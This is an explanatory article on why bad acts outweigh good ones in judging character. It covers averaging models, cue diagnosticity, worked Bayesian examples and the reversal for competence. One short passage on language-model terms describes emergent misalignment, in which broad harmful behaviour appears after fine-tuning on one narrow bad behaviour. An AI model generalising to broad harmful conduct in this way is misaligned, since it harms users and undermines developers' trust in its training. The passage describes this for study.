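# Why Bad Acts Count for More Than Good Ones in Judging Character, and Whether Language Models Judge the Same Way

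## What is a negativity effect in judging people?

The negativity effect is psychologists' finding that a bad act or trait changes people's overall judgment of a person more than an equally extreme good one does. For example, a man might return a lost wallet with the money still inside, then steal from a colleague a week later. Most people who know of both acts would consider him dishonest. If the two acts counted equally, they would have no opinion of his honesty either way.

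In impression formation, people combine what they know about someone into one overall judgment. A trait inference is a narrower conclusion about a person's lasting character or ability, drawn from what the person did ("he took the money, so he is dishonest"). Many of the judgments in this research fall into two domains, morality and competence. The morality domain covers honesty, fairness and integrity, and research on trust calls it integrity. The competence domain covers skill and intelligence, and older papers call it ability. Returning the wallet and robbing the colleague both belong to the morality domain.

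The definition compares acts or traits that are equally extreme. Extremity is how far an act or trait is from neutral, in either direction. If a murder counts for more than holding a door open, that isn't evidence of a negativity effect, because the murder is much more extreme. Researchers therefore have to establish that the good act is as good as the bad act is bad before they test for the effect.

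### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually test for a negativity effect by first asking one group of people to rate how favourable single acts or traits are. They then pick a good item and a bad item equally far from neutral, present both as facts about one person, and ask for an overall rating of that person. If good and bad count equally, the rating should fall halfway between the ratings of the two items. A negativity effect is a rating below that halfway point.

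The model behind this test is a weighted average. Write s₁ and s₂ for the favourability of the two items and w₁ and w₂ for their weights:

judgment = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Fuller versions add a term for a rater's impression before learning anything. Suppose raters rate returning the wallet +6 and the theft −6. With equal weights, the judgment is 0. If the theft has twice the weight, the judgment is (6 − 12)/3 = −2, so raters judge the stranger mildly bad.

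*Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 2001) describes an early test that the psychologist Norman Anderson ran in 1965, when he was trying to show that people do average in this way. He gave participants sets of traits that supposedly belonged to one person, with good and bad traits equally far from neutral, and asked for an overall impression. People with only bad traits were rated farther below the midpoint than people with only good traits were rated above it. When a person had both kinds, the bad traits lowered the rating more than averaging predicted, but the good traits didn't raise it more than predicted. Wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result, because it went against the model Anderson was defending.

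Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, examined the failure of averaging more closely. He took his adjectives from Anderson's published list of 555 traits, each rated for likeableness from 0 to 6. "Understanding" has a value of 5.49 and "obnoxious" a value of 0.48, so they are almost equally far from the midpoint. In his first experiment, 300 students each read 25 pairs of adjectives, imagined a person with both traits, and rated how much they would like that person on a scale from 1 to 9. A likeable trait raised the rating a good deal when the other trait was likeable too, but much less when the other trait was bad. Averaging with fixed weights can't explain this, because replacing "obnoxious" with "understanding" would then raise the rating by the same amount whatever the other trait was.

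Birnbaum then let the weights differ between the five levels of likeableness. In the best fit, the least likeable traits had a weight of 1.92, the most likeable 0.90, and those in the middle 0.67, the lowest of the five, so a trait's extremity mattered as well as its badness. With his estimates, the formula above gives a person with one trait from the least likeable level and one from the most likeable a rating of about 3.5, between "dislike" and "dislike slightly". Equal weights would give about 4.7, just below neutral.

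These weights are a convenient description of the judgments, but other formulas also fit. Birnbaum got much of the same improvement by adding a single parameter that makes the judgment depend on how far apart the two traits are. Birnbaum (1972) had already found in *Morality Judgments* that simple averaging failed for pairs of objectionable acts, such as pocketing a waitress's tip and poisoning a neighbour's dog, and that the distance between the acts mattered. Some combinations also seem to change what a trait means. Students in the 1974 experiment liked a self-confident, malicious person less than a shy, malicious one, although self-confidence was the more likeable trait when paired with other traits. Birnbaum guessed that the confident person seemed more likely to act on the malice.

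There is good evidence that the effect lies in people's judgments rather than in the rating scale. People might average the traits but use the 1-to-9 scale unevenly, so that a step near the top stands for a smaller difference than a step near the bottom. Birnbaum found that stretching the scale in the right places removed most of the discrepancy in his first experiment. He therefore had students rate how much more they would like one imaginary person than another, each described by two traits. Stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the ratings, and the order of these ratings contradicted the averaging model.

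It is less clear whether bad traits are stronger on their own or only when combined with good ones. Rozin and Royzman (2001), in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, distinguish the two possibilities. Negative potency means that a bad event has more effect than a good event of the same objective size. Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad events is judged worse than the sum of the subjective values of its parts. In their example, losing $100 feels as bad as winning $150 feels good, which shows negative potency. If losing $100 and winning $150 on the same day still feels bad overall, the combination also shows negativity dominance.

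Anderson's result for people with only bad traits suggests that the negativity effect doesn't require a mix of good and bad. But Rozin and Royzman also cite a 2000 study by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis that compared wholly good people with wholly bad ones and found no negativity effect. Rozin and Royzman conclude that in impressions of people the effect is mainly one of dominance. The stranger with the wallet is therefore the safest example of the effect, because that person's record contains both good and bad acts.

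### Attention, weight and evidence

Calling bad information "stronger" may mean three things. It may get more attention, so that people notice it sooner or look at it longer. It may get more weight, so that it changes the final judgment more. Or it may be better evidence, so that someone who reasons correctly should learn more from it. The first two are facts about the judge, while the third also depends on how honest and dishonest people actually behave.

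Fiske (1980), in *Attention and weight in person perception*, measured attention and weight together. In a preliminary study and a main study, a total of 126 undergraduates rated the likeability of 16 people shown on slides. Each person appeared in two photographs, one showing how sociable the person was and the other how active in civic life. Fiske had already scaled the behaviours for how good or bad they were and how extreme. The students controlled the slide changer, so Fiske used the time they spent on each slide to measure attention, and calculated the weights from their likeability ratings with Anderson's model. Students gave more weight to negative behaviours and to extreme behaviours, and also looked at them longer.

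Fiske explained this by proposing that people look for informative behaviour, and that negative and extreme behaviours are informative. Looking times and weights cannot establish that they are. Students might have looked longer at an unpleasant photograph because it was unpleasant. The behaviours also concerned sociability and civic activity, so the study shows what makes people likeable or unlikeable but provides little evidence about honesty.

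Words for bad traits can draw more attention than words for good ones even when they carry no extra information. Rozin and Royzman describe a 1991 experiment in which Pratto and John showed people words for traits and asked them to name the colour of the ink. People responded more slowly when the trait was undesirable, which suggests that the word's meaning had caught their attention. The difference remained when the experimenters took account of how common, and so how diagnostic, the traits were.

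In hiring, unfavourable facts can count for more than favourable ones without being better evidence about the candidate. Baumeister and colleagues report a 1961 study by Bolster and Springbett of how interviewers change their minds. Interviewers who leaned towards hiring needed on average 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to switch to rejection, while those who leaned towards rejection needed 8.8 favourable pieces to switch to hiring. Hiring a bad employee may cost a firm more than turning away a good one, and an interviewer who knows this can sensibly demand more proof before saying yes.

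Averaging is an odd way to handle evidence. Suppose a judge knows that someone has done one very generous thing, then learns of a second, mildly generous one. The second act is further evidence of generosity, so it should raise the judge's rating a little, but a plain average lowers it. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a study of how people draw inferences from samples, describes two of the best-supported findings about human judgment: people often seem to average, and they usually revise too little in tasks that call for revising probabilities. So a weight that fits someone's ratings does not measure how strong the evidence was.

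*Negativity and descriptive extremity in impression formation* (1980), which used traits related to risk-taking, proposed that negative traits describe more extreme behaviour than positive traits do, and describe it more definitely. If that is right, a positive and a negative trait matched to be equally far from neutral in favourability can still differ in how much information they give about a person's behaviour. Part of the apparent extra weight of negative traits would then come from the content of the words.

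### Is there a general law that bad outweighs good?

Baumeister and colleagues think the negativity effect in impressions is part of a much broader pattern. In their review, bad events affect moods, relationships, learning and health more strongly or for longer than comparable good events. People report more distress at losing a sum of money than pleasure at gaining it. In one diary study, a bad day lowered well-being the next day, while a good day did not noticeably affect it. The reviewers looked for an area where good was consistently stronger and found none. They explain the pattern by evolution, since ignoring a danger even once may kill an animal, while missing an opportunity does it little harm.

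The review is broad rather than systematic. The reviewers started with about 100 replies to an e-mail they sent to members of a society of psychologists, and they say that agreement across areas mattered more to them than the strength of the evidence in each. Rozin and Royzman independently reached a similar conclusion the same year, with more qualifications. Besides arguing for potency and dominance, they argue that bad events grow worse faster as they approach than good events grow better, and that people have a richer vocabulary for the bad. But they call the bias "far from universal", and they partly disagree with Baumeister and colleagues about memory, because they think most of the evidence shows that people remember good things better.

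Even if the general law holds, it explains very little about how people judge the stranger with the wallet. It predicts that the theft will count for more, but not that people will conclude he is dishonest rather than clumsy or cold, or that they will expect him to lie about his expenses but not to fail an exam. Explaining these inferences about his character takes some account of what theft reveals about a person. An evolved alertness to danger also doesn't settle whether the inferences are right. It would be a good reason to be careful around the stranger whatever one believed about his character.

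Baumeister and colleagues accept that cue diagnosticity, meaning how well an act separates people who have a trait from people who lack it, explains many of the findings on impressions. They object that it cannot explain trauma or a learned aversion to a food. That is true, but a theory of how people judge character does not have to explain food aversions.

Rozin and Royzman have a better objection, which is that heroic acts are surely as rare and as revealing as murders, yet one rescue does not make up for one killing. They asked a few hundred psychology students how many lives a murderer would have to save, on separate occasions and each time at the risk of his own, before he deserved forgiveness. The median answer was 25. The data were unpublished, and the question was about forgiveness, not character. A student could think that a man who had risked his life ten times was now brave and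 good and still hold the murder against him. Still, the figure shows that people's moral verdicts can depend on more than the evidence about someone's character.

### Terms for language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and a base model is one that developers have trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A model's persona is the character it presents, including its typical values and manner. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. At first sight, this resembles the way people infer a dishonest character from a single theft. But whether language models judge people in stories as human readers do is a separate question from whether a model that developers have trained to behave badly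 in one way generalises from its own behaviour in the same lopsided way.

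## Why should an immoral act be stronger evidence than a moral one?

Dishonest people often do honest things. A thief pays for most of what he takes home, tells his friends the truth, and may well hand in a lost wallet if someone is watching. But honest people hardly ever steal. A theft is therefore much stronger evidence of someone's character than an honest act is, which may be why people give it more weight.

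In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer developed a version of this idea using schemata, which are people's assumptions about how someone with a given trait will behave. For honesty, they proposed a "hierarchically restrictive" schema, in which people expect a very honest person to keep to honest acts but a very dishonest person to act either way, depending partly on what the situation rewards.

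*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) explains that the schema also covers people in the middle. People assume that someone slightly dishonest will sometimes do something very honest, but they don't expect anything very dishonest from someone slightly honest or slightly dishonest. This partly answers Rozin and Royzman's objection that heroic acts are as rare as murders but don't make up for them. A rare good act is weak evidence of good character if people think a fairly bad person might do it too.

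Reeder, Henderson and Sullivan tested the schema in 1982 by asking participants what people with various traits would try to do, would be able to do, and generally do. When there was a reward for acting out of character, participants thought a very dishonest person was more likely to try to act very honestly than a very honest person was to try to act very dishonestly. The results for what people generally do were less clear. Participants expected people with moderate traits to do very good things more often than very bad things, but showed no clear asymmetry when the trait was extreme and the behaviour moderate. The evidence for the schema was therefore strongest when participants imagined someone with a motive to act out of character.

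### The cue-diagnosticity account

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston turned this idea into a general theory of how people weigh evidence about one another, which they published in 1987 and compared with older explanations in a 1989 review. In their theory, people weigh an act by its cue diagnosticity, or how well it separates people who have a trait from people who don't. Bad acts count for more in judgments of honesty only because they separate honest from dishonest people better, and good acts can count for more in judgments of competence for the same reason.

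The theory would be empty if the only sign of an act's diagnosticity were the weight people gave it. Skowronski and Carlston therefore measured people's expectations separately. In their first experiment, participants estimated how likely an honest person and a dishonest person were to perform acts at five levels, from extremely honest to extremely dishonest. The researchers used an index called cue validity, which in its standard form is:

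cue validity for dishonesty = P(act | dishonest) / [P(act | dishonest) + P(act | honest)]

The vertical bar means "given that the person is". An act that honest and dishonest people are equally likely to perform has a cue validity of 0.5, and one that only dishonest people perform has a cue validity of 1. Participants thought that honest people were less likely to act dishonestly than dishonest people were to act honestly, as Reeder and Brewer's schema implies. In the second experiment, people judged someone from a combination of acts, and dishonest acts outweighed honest ones in their judgments of morality.

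The results of the two experiments are consistent, but Rusconi and colleagues point out that the first experiment pooled moderate and extreme acts when comparing honest and dishonest people, and that honesty was the only moral trait it included. A few extreme acts, such as a large fraud, could have produced most of the asymmetry.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dishonest person who has the chance to steal from a colleague does so with probability 0.20, and an honest person with probability 0.01. Suppose also that an honest person who finds a wallet returns it with probability 0.90, and a dishonest person with probability 0.50. The likelihood ratio of an act as evidence of a trait is the act's probability if the person has the trait divided by its probability if the person lacks it. The ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20 for the theft as evidence of dishonesty and 0.90/0.50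 = 1.8 for the return as evidence of honesty.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a judge multiplies the odds by this ratio. A judge who thinks a stranger is equally likely to be honest or dishonest starts with odds of 1 to 1. After the theft, the odds are 20 to 1 in favor of dishonesty, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. The table also gives the figures for passing up each opportunity.

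| What the stranger does | Probability if honest | Probability if dishonest | Likelihood ratio | Judgment from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals from a colleague | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 for dishonesty | 95% dishonest |
| Could steal, but doesn't | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.24 for honesty | 55% honest |
| Returns a lost wallet | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 for honesty | 64% honest |
| Keeps the wallet | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 for dishonesty | 83% dishonest |

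In the example, four out of five dishonest people don't steal when they have the chance. Theft is still strong evidence of dishonesty, because honest people steal much less often.

If the stranger returns one wallet and also steals, the odds are 20/1.8, or about 11 to 1, for dishonesty. Five returns multiply the odds of honesty by 1.8⁵, or 18.9, just short of the 20 needed to cancel the theft. A sixth raises the multiplier to 34, and the judge should then put the chance that the stranger is honest at 63%. So it takes six good acts to outweigh one bad one, even though the judge has no special dislike of theft and does the arithmetic correctly.

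The judge's average opinion of strangers still stays the same. If half of all people are honest, a judge who watches strangers with a chance to steal will see a theft about 10% of the time and become much more suspicious. The rest of the time, the judge will become slightly more trusting. The theory predicts large, infrequent losses of good opinion and small, frequent gains, which cancel out exactly on average.

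Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the acts are independent once the judge knows what kind of person the stranger is. Among dishonest people, for example, those who return one wallet must be no more likely than the others to return the next. Real people are probably more consistent than that. In the extreme case, anyone who returns one wallet returns every wallet. Six returns then give the same ratio as one, 1.8, and no number of returns outweighs the theft.

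A good act can count against someone. Suppose that every dishonest person who steals from a colleague first returns a wallet to win the colleague's trust, while honest people's acts stay independent. The probability of a return followed by a theft is then 0.20 for a dishonest person and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for an honest one, a ratio of about 22. The theft alone had a ratio of 20, so the returned wallet makes the stranger slightly more likely to be dishonest.

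### Ordinary lapses are different

Most of the immoral acts people see are minor ones, such as queue-jumping, half-truths and small favours to friends, rather than serious ones like theft from a colleague. Rusconi and colleagues studied expectations about such minor behaviour and found the opposite of what Reeder and Brewer's schema would suggest.

In their first study, 48 Italian students estimated how likely a person with a given trait was to act against it, such as how likely an honest person was to behave dishonestly, or a dishonest person to behave honestly. Across 15 moral traits, the students rated the good person's lapses about 5.6 percentage points more likely than the bad person's good deeds. The gap was 7.4 points for three traits that the researchers had matched so that the good and bad ends were equally far from neutral. Later studies found a gap in the same direction when students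 estimated how many times out of ten someone would act out of character, and when 221 Americans and Italians gave percentages.

The gap was small in most of these studies. It was only 0.28 points for moral traits when another 88 people, nearly all Italian, rated concrete acts on a scale from 0 to 10. The choice of acts may also have affected the gap. The researchers picked the acts that other participants most often came up with. A sincere person's lapses included omitting some information and covering for somebody, which many people would not think very insincere. So the good person's lapses may have been less extreme than the bad person's good deeds.

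Rusconi and colleagues think their result helps to explain why a good reputation is easy to lose, since people expect a moral person to do more things that would contradict it. More such lapses would give that person more chances to lose the reputation, but each one should also do less damage. Suppose people think a fair person acts unfairly 30% of the time and an unfair person acts fairly 25% of the time. These figures are invented, but the gap between them is close to the one in the first study. An unfair act is then 0.75/0.30 = 2.5 times as likely to come from an unfair person as from a fair one, while a fair act is 0.70/0.25 = 2.8 times as likely to come from a fair person as from an unfair one, which makes the good act slightly better evidence than the bad one.

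The cue-diagnosticity theory therefore predicts no negativity effect for ordinary lapses, and this seems to be right. Rusconi and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment by Wojciszke and two colleagues in which two very bad acts, such as causing an accident and driving off, outweighed two very good ones, but moderately bad acts did not outweigh moderately good ones. This supports the claim that people weigh acts by how well they distinguish honest people from dishonest people, and it is a problem for the claim that dishonest people always seem more flexible.

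### Other explanations

Diagnosticity is one of several explanations, and most of the others also predict that a theft will count for more than a returned wallet. We can distinguish them from diagnosticity only by testing cases where their predictions differ from it.

Bad acts may count for more because they are rare. Fiske thought that people look for informative behaviour, and rare behaviour is often informative because it sets someone apart from others. But a rare act may reveal nothing about honesty. Few people pay for groceries entirely in small coins, and those who do are presumably no more or less honest than anyone else. Rarity and diagnosticity also lead to different predictions about places where bad acts are common. If everybody in an office stole twice as often as in the example, the probabilities would be 0.40 and 0.02. The ratio would still be 20, so a theft should count as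 much as before if diagnosticity matters, but less if rarity does.

People also may not think immoral behaviour is rare. In the second study by Rusconi and colleagues, 52 students estimated how many people in ten had each good trait. From these estimates and the students' expectations about behaviour, the researchers calculated that the students must think moral behaviour occurs less than half the time. Anyone would consider murder and serious fraud rare, though, so rarity may still matter for extreme acts.

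Another possibility is automatic vigilance, in which anything bad catches people's attention before they have considered what it means. The slower naming of ink colours for undesirable trait words, described in the previous section, is good evidence that something like this happens. Baumeister and colleagues leave open whether the general tendency is innate or acquired by each person in adapting to daily life. Either way, vigilance should lead people to give weight to bad facts that have no bearing on character, such as a disfiguring illness, and diagnosticity should not. Vigilance should also work in much the same way for every kind of bad behaviour, but it doesn't seem to. In a 2016 study by Meindl and two colleagues, reported by Rusconi and colleagues, people inferred an immoral character from an immoral act more readily than an unsociable character from a cold one. Vigilance could explain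 why people notice a theft first, but not why they draw a conclusion about honesty from it.

A more serious competing explanation is that some mistakes about character do more harm than others. Someone who trusts a dishonest person may lose a great deal, while someone who distrusts an honest person usually loses only an opportunity. Rusconi and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people protect themselves by assuming a moral person may behave badly, and would rather be wrong about that than trust someone who then does.

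Unequal losses and gains could make a judge's decisions lopsided even if the judge's beliefs are not. Suppose the judge can make a loan that gains $10 if the borrower is honest and loses $100 if not. The loan is worth making only if the odds of honesty are better than 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Starting from even odds, one returned wallet raises the probability to 64%, so the judge should still refuse. It takes four returned wallets to justify the loan, or ten if the borrower has also stolen once. Someone who saw only the decisions might conclude that the judge was ignoring good behaviour.

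If people give bad acts more weight because a wrong judgment could hurt them, the effect should grow when they have more to lose, and it should be larger for "would you lend him money?" than for "is he honest?". Diagnosticity gives no reason for the belief itself to change with the stakes. The interviewers in the previous section had something to lose, but people reading about a stranger they will never meet do not, so an effect among them is harder to explain this way. They could still be applying a habit of caution learned in situations where mistakes mattered.

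### Are good people more alike than bad people?

Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach have argued that good traits resemble one another more than bad traits do. One reason may be that there are more ways to be bad than to be good. A person can talk too much or too little, or spend too freely or too meanly, and the good amount lies in between. We therefore learn more about how someone differs from others when we learn that they are bad in a particular way than when we learn that they are good.

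Zorn (2025) develops this idea in *How People's Positive Versus Negative Attributes Shape Impression Formation and Person Perception*, a dissertation supervised by Unkelbach. It starts from the premise that positive information is more frequent and less diverse than negative information. Its studies of simulated online dating suggested that negative traits were more informative for people's choices because they were more diverse.

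More surprisingly, Zorn found that positive information was more revealing for attitudes, meaning what people like and dislike. People expected to learn more about someone from that person's likes than from their dislikes, and they preferred those who shared their likes to those who shared their dislikes. Zorn attributes this to the same difference in diversity that makes bad traits informative. A rule that bad information always counts for more cannot explain the results for attitudes.

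The similarity of good traits may partly explain why some acts are more diagnostic than others, rather than being a competing explanation. The cue-diagnosticity theory doesn't explain where the probabilities come from, and it could accommodate Zorn's results about attitudes if likes separate people better than dislikes do. But similarity adds a prediction about what happens as information accumulates. If good traits overlap, learning that someone is kind already suggests that the person is generous and warm, so hearing about the generosity adds little. A second bad trait is more likely to add new information. This is the same failure of independence as in the worked example, but it affects good traits more than bad ones. An experimenter could test the prediction by matching single good and bad traits for diagnosticity, then checking whether the second and third good traits lose their influence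 faster than the second and third bad ones.

An older explanation, proposed by Wyer and Birnbaum in the 1970s, is that words for bad traits cover a narrower range than words for good or neutral ones. *Negativity and descriptive extremity in impression formation* makes a similar proposal. If this is right, the negativity effect should disappear once the good and bad descriptions are equally precise. If diagnosticity is the cause, the effect should remain wherever the acts still differ in how well they distinguish good people from bad ones. A fair test would replace "dishonest" with an exact account of a theft and "honest" with an exact account of a returned wallet.

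### Bias or sound inference?

None of the psychology so far shows that people are wrong to give a theft more weight. *Errors and Mistakes* (Funder, 1987) distinguishes an error, a judgment in an experiment that departs from a model of how people should judge, from a mistake, a wrong judgment about the real world. If averaging is the standard, people commit an error when they give bad traits more weight than averaging would. But someone who averaged a theft and a returned wallet into a neutral opinion would often be making a mistake about the person.

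The experiments on diagnosticity show that people's judgments agree with their own expectations about honest and dishonest behaviour. This is some evidence that people reason well, but not that their expectations are accurate. They might believe that honest people almost never steal because the thieves they see in films are villains, or because nobody tells them about the small thefts of respectable colleagues. Their judgments could also shape their expectations, since someone who already feels that a single theft proves a person dishonest will naturally tell a researcher that honest people don't steal.

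To find out whether the extra weight given to immoral acts is sound, researchers would need to follow the same people through many comparable opportunities to behave well or badly. Leaving wallets in the street and counting how many come back would give only an overall rate of return, not separate rates for honest and dishonest people. The researchers would also have to measure honesty separately from the act they wanted to test, because if "dishonest" simply means "has stolen", a theft is perfect evidence by definition. They could classify people by their behaviour on other occasions, such as whether they reported their expenses truthfully, and then compare how often each group stole and how often each group returned a wallet. Records of repeated acts by the same person would show how far the acts were from being independent.

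These data could show that people are right to give immoral acts more weight than moral ones, but that they give them too much. If the real ratio for theft were 5 instead of 20, three returned wallets would outweigh it, and a judge who demanded six would be treating the thief unfairly. The data could also show that people give both kinds of act too little weight. A reader might move from 50% to only 75% after a theft that justified 95%, and from 50% to 55% after a returned wallet. The theft would have influenced the reader much more than the return, but the reader would still be underreacting to both.

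Even people who weigh each act correctly can hold on to mistaken bad opinions longer than mistaken good ones. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, points out that people tend to keep seeing those they like and avoid those they don't. Someone who wrongly trusts a colleague will probably spend more time with him and discover the mistake, but someone who wrongly distrusts him may keep away and never see the honest behaviour that would correct it. Denrell's account predicts that bad first impressions will change more often when people can't avoid each other, such as when they share an office. Diagnosticity alone doesn't predict this, since a theft is equally strong evidence whether or not they share one.

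## When does the effect reverse or disappear?

In judgments of skill, one success can count for more than several failures. Someone who solves a very hard mathematics problem is almost certainly good at mathematics, because people without the ability hardly ever solve such problems. Failing to solve one is weaker evidence of a lack of ability, because good mathematicians can get stuck too. According to the cue-diagnosticity theory, people weigh acts by how well they separate those who have a trait from those who lack it. If so, good performances should often count for more than bad ones in judgments of competence.

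The arithmetic works as it did in the example of the theft and the wallet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an able person solves the problem with probability 0.40 and an unable person with probability 0.02. Solving it then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.02 = 20 as evidence of ability, while failing has a ratio of only 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, as evidence of inability. The table also includes a very easy problem, for which failing is stronger evidence than solving.

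| Performance | Probability if able | Probability if unable | Likelihood ratio | Judgment from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a very hard problem | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 for ability | 95% able |
| Fails a very hard problem | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.6 for inability | 62% unable |
| Solves a very easy problem | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.6 for ability | 62% able |
| Fails a very easy problem | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 for inability | 95% unable |

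If someone solves one very hard problem and fails another, the odds are still about 12 to 1 that the person is able. With one success and six failures, the odds still slightly favour ability, but a seventh failure makes inability more likely. As with the wallets, this assumes the results are independent.

As the last two rows show, the theory predicts that good news about competence counts more than bad news for some jobs but not for others. Dispensing medicines consists mostly of doing easy tasks reliably, so an employer hiring for that job should give more weight to a mistake than to a day without one. An employer hiring a research mathematician should give more weight to a success than to a failure.

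Honesty differs from competence because honest acts are seldom difficult. A dishonest person can return a wallet if it benefits them, but someone who lacks the ability can't solve a hard problem however large the prize. In a 1982 study, Reeder, Henderson and Sullivan found this difference in people's assumptions about traits. According to Rusconi and colleagues, the researchers' questions about competence concerned what people could do rather than what they would try to do. Participants thought it unlikely that a very unintelligent person could play a highly intelligent one, but they thought a very intelligent person more capable of playing someone very unintelligent.

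### Tests of the reversal

In Skowronski and Carlston's two 1987 experiments, the effect reversed when people judged intelligence instead of morality. Participants estimated how likely intelligent and stupid people were to perform acts that ranged from very intelligent to very stupid, and they also estimated how honest and dishonest people would behave. They expected intelligent people to act stupidly more often than stupid people would act intelligently, but they expected dishonest people to act honestly more often than honest people would act dishonestly. Judgments in the second experiment followed these expectations. Intelligent acts outweighed stupid ones when people judged intelligence, while dishonest acts outweighed honest ones when they judged morality.

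This supports the theory better than the honesty result alone does, because the researchers used the same method in both domains and got opposite effects. But it has the same weakness as the honesty result, and a few brilliant feats might have produced most of the difference.

Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions in the morality and ability domains*, tried to explain both halves of the pattern by how common people think the acts are. In a behavioural study, they tested whether an act's weight was linked to how common people thought it was. In a second study, they scanned participants' brains during the task of revising impressions of people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood flow and oxygen as a sign of neural activity.

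Studies of this kind present a series of acts that changes direction partway through. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) give an example from the 2013 work in which Laura translates for a foreigner in a restaurant, gives money to charity, then heckles a woman speaking about human rights. Experimenters can compare impressions of the person before and after the change. They can do the same for competence by using acts that show ability or a lack of it.

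Participants gave more weight to acts they thought were less common, which were immoral acts when they judged morality and highly able acts when they judged ability. The brain scans partly fit this pattern. Activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a region low on the outer side of the frontal lobe, increased more when participants revised an impression because of a diagnostic act, and it varied with how common they thought the act was. Three regions on the left side of the brain at first showed a similar pattern, but in further analysis they responded mainly to immoral acts.

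So activity in one region followed diagnosticity in both domains, and several other regions seem to have responded to immorality in particular. *Neural dissociations between meaningful and mere inconsistency in impression updating* (Mende-Siedlecki and Todorov), a later imaging study, also found that left prefrontal regions responded to unexpected immoral behaviour. It is hard to say how much the imaging adds to the ratings, because more activity in a region doesn't show that a person is weighing evidence, let alone weighing it correctly. Still, the left-sided results suggest that people may react to immorality in a way that has no equivalent for competence, even if diagnosticity explains much of their final judgment.

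### What the reversal rules out

A general preference for negative information can't explain the reversal. If bad facts always attracted more attention or had more force, a stupid mistake would outweigh a clever solution, just as a theft outweighs a returned wallet. Automatic vigilance could perhaps explain why the negativity effect is smaller for competence, since a colleague who is bad at mathematics is less of a threat than one who steals. But it couldn't explain why the good act counts for more.

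The consequences of misjudging someone don't easily explain it either. Someone choosing a surgeon has more to lose by picking an incompetent one than by passing over a good one, so caution should make failures count for more. The explanation might work where the possible gains are large and the losses small, as when a publisher looks for a bestselling novelist among writers who cost little to try. But participants who read about strangers in an experiment have nothing to gain from finding talent.

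If words for bad traits are narrower than words for good ones, that also predicts an effect in the same direction for morality and ability, unless "stupid" is a broader word than "intelligent". Rarity remains a rival explanation because it also predicts that brilliant acts and dishonest acts will count for more. Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues treat rarity as the source of diagnosticity.

But a rare success that is due to luck may, like a rare way of paying for groceries, reveal nothing about the person. An experiment could describe a fund manager's one very good year, then ask participants how often skilled managers have such years and, separately, how often unskilled managers do. Asking only how common such years are among all managers can't distinguish the two explanations.

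People can also misjudge how common an act is. The website Human Progress quotes a summary of 11 experiments in which participants could lie anonymously for money and estimated how many others would lie. Across 31 comparisons and 8,126 participants, people overestimated the share who lied by an average of 13.6 percentage points. If acts count for more when they seem rare, these people should give lies less weight than they would if they knew the true rate. The finding also makes it less likely that immoral acts count for so much because people think too well of others. However, it concerns people in general and doesn't show what participants expect of someone they already consider honest.

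### When good and bad acts don't conflict

The negativity effect can disappear even in the morality domain. In 2000, Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis found no effect when they compared wholly good people with wholly bad ones, but they did find it when a person's acts conflicted morally. Rozin and Royzman attributed this to negativity dominance.

The likelihood ratios suggest a simpler explanation. The earlier figures were 20 for a theft and 1.8 for a returned wallet. If a judge can express an opinion only as a probability, someone who returns six wallets is honest with a probability of about 97%, and someone who steals six times is dishonest with a probability of almost 100%. These probabilities are nearly the same distance from 50%, so an experiment with a few dozen participants probably wouldn't detect the difference. But someone who returns one wallet and steals once is dishonest with a probability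 of about 92%, far from the 50% that would be neutral.

In this example, each theft is equally strong evidence in the consistent and mixed records, but the scale leaves no room to show it in the consistent one. If that explains the 2000 result, the effect should reappear for consistent records with fewer or weaker acts. After a single act, the probability that the person is dishonest is 95% for the theft, while the probability that they are honest is only 64% for the returned wallet. This explanation would also make Anderson's opposite result for people with only good or only bad traits easier to understand, since the result would depend on how close the ratings were to the ends of the scale.

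### Extremity, categories and measures

In a 2020 review of the negativity effect in the morality domain, Rusconi and others list four main boundary conditions: consistency, how extreme the acts are, the level of categorisation, and the type of measure.

The clearest evidence concerns how extreme the act is. In a 1993 experiment by Wojciszke and two colleagues, only extreme acts produced a negativity effect in judgments of morality. Rusconi and colleagues report that the same research found a positivity effect for competence, even with moderate acts. Their own combined analysis of several small studies found that people's expectations match this effect. People think a moderately competent person is more likely to act incompetently than a moderately incompetent person is to act competently. The analysis found a gap in the same direction for morality.

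In everyday behaviour, the contrast between judgments of honesty and judgments of skill may be milder than the theft and the mathematics problem suggest. Ordinary successes still count for more than ordinary failures when people judge skill, but ordinary dishonest acts count about as much as ordinary decent ones when they judge honesty. Bad acts count for more than good ones in judgments of honesty only when the acts are extreme.

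The level of categorisation is how broad a category the judge has in mind. A theft from a colleague might have a ratio of 20 as evidence that someone is dishonest about money, but a lower ratio as evidence that the person is immoral in general, since some people who would never steal are cruel or disloyal. A judge considering the broader category should therefore change opinion less. Returning a wallet is also weaker evidence of good character in general than of honesty about money, so the size of the negativity effect for a broad category depends on which act weakens more as evidence.

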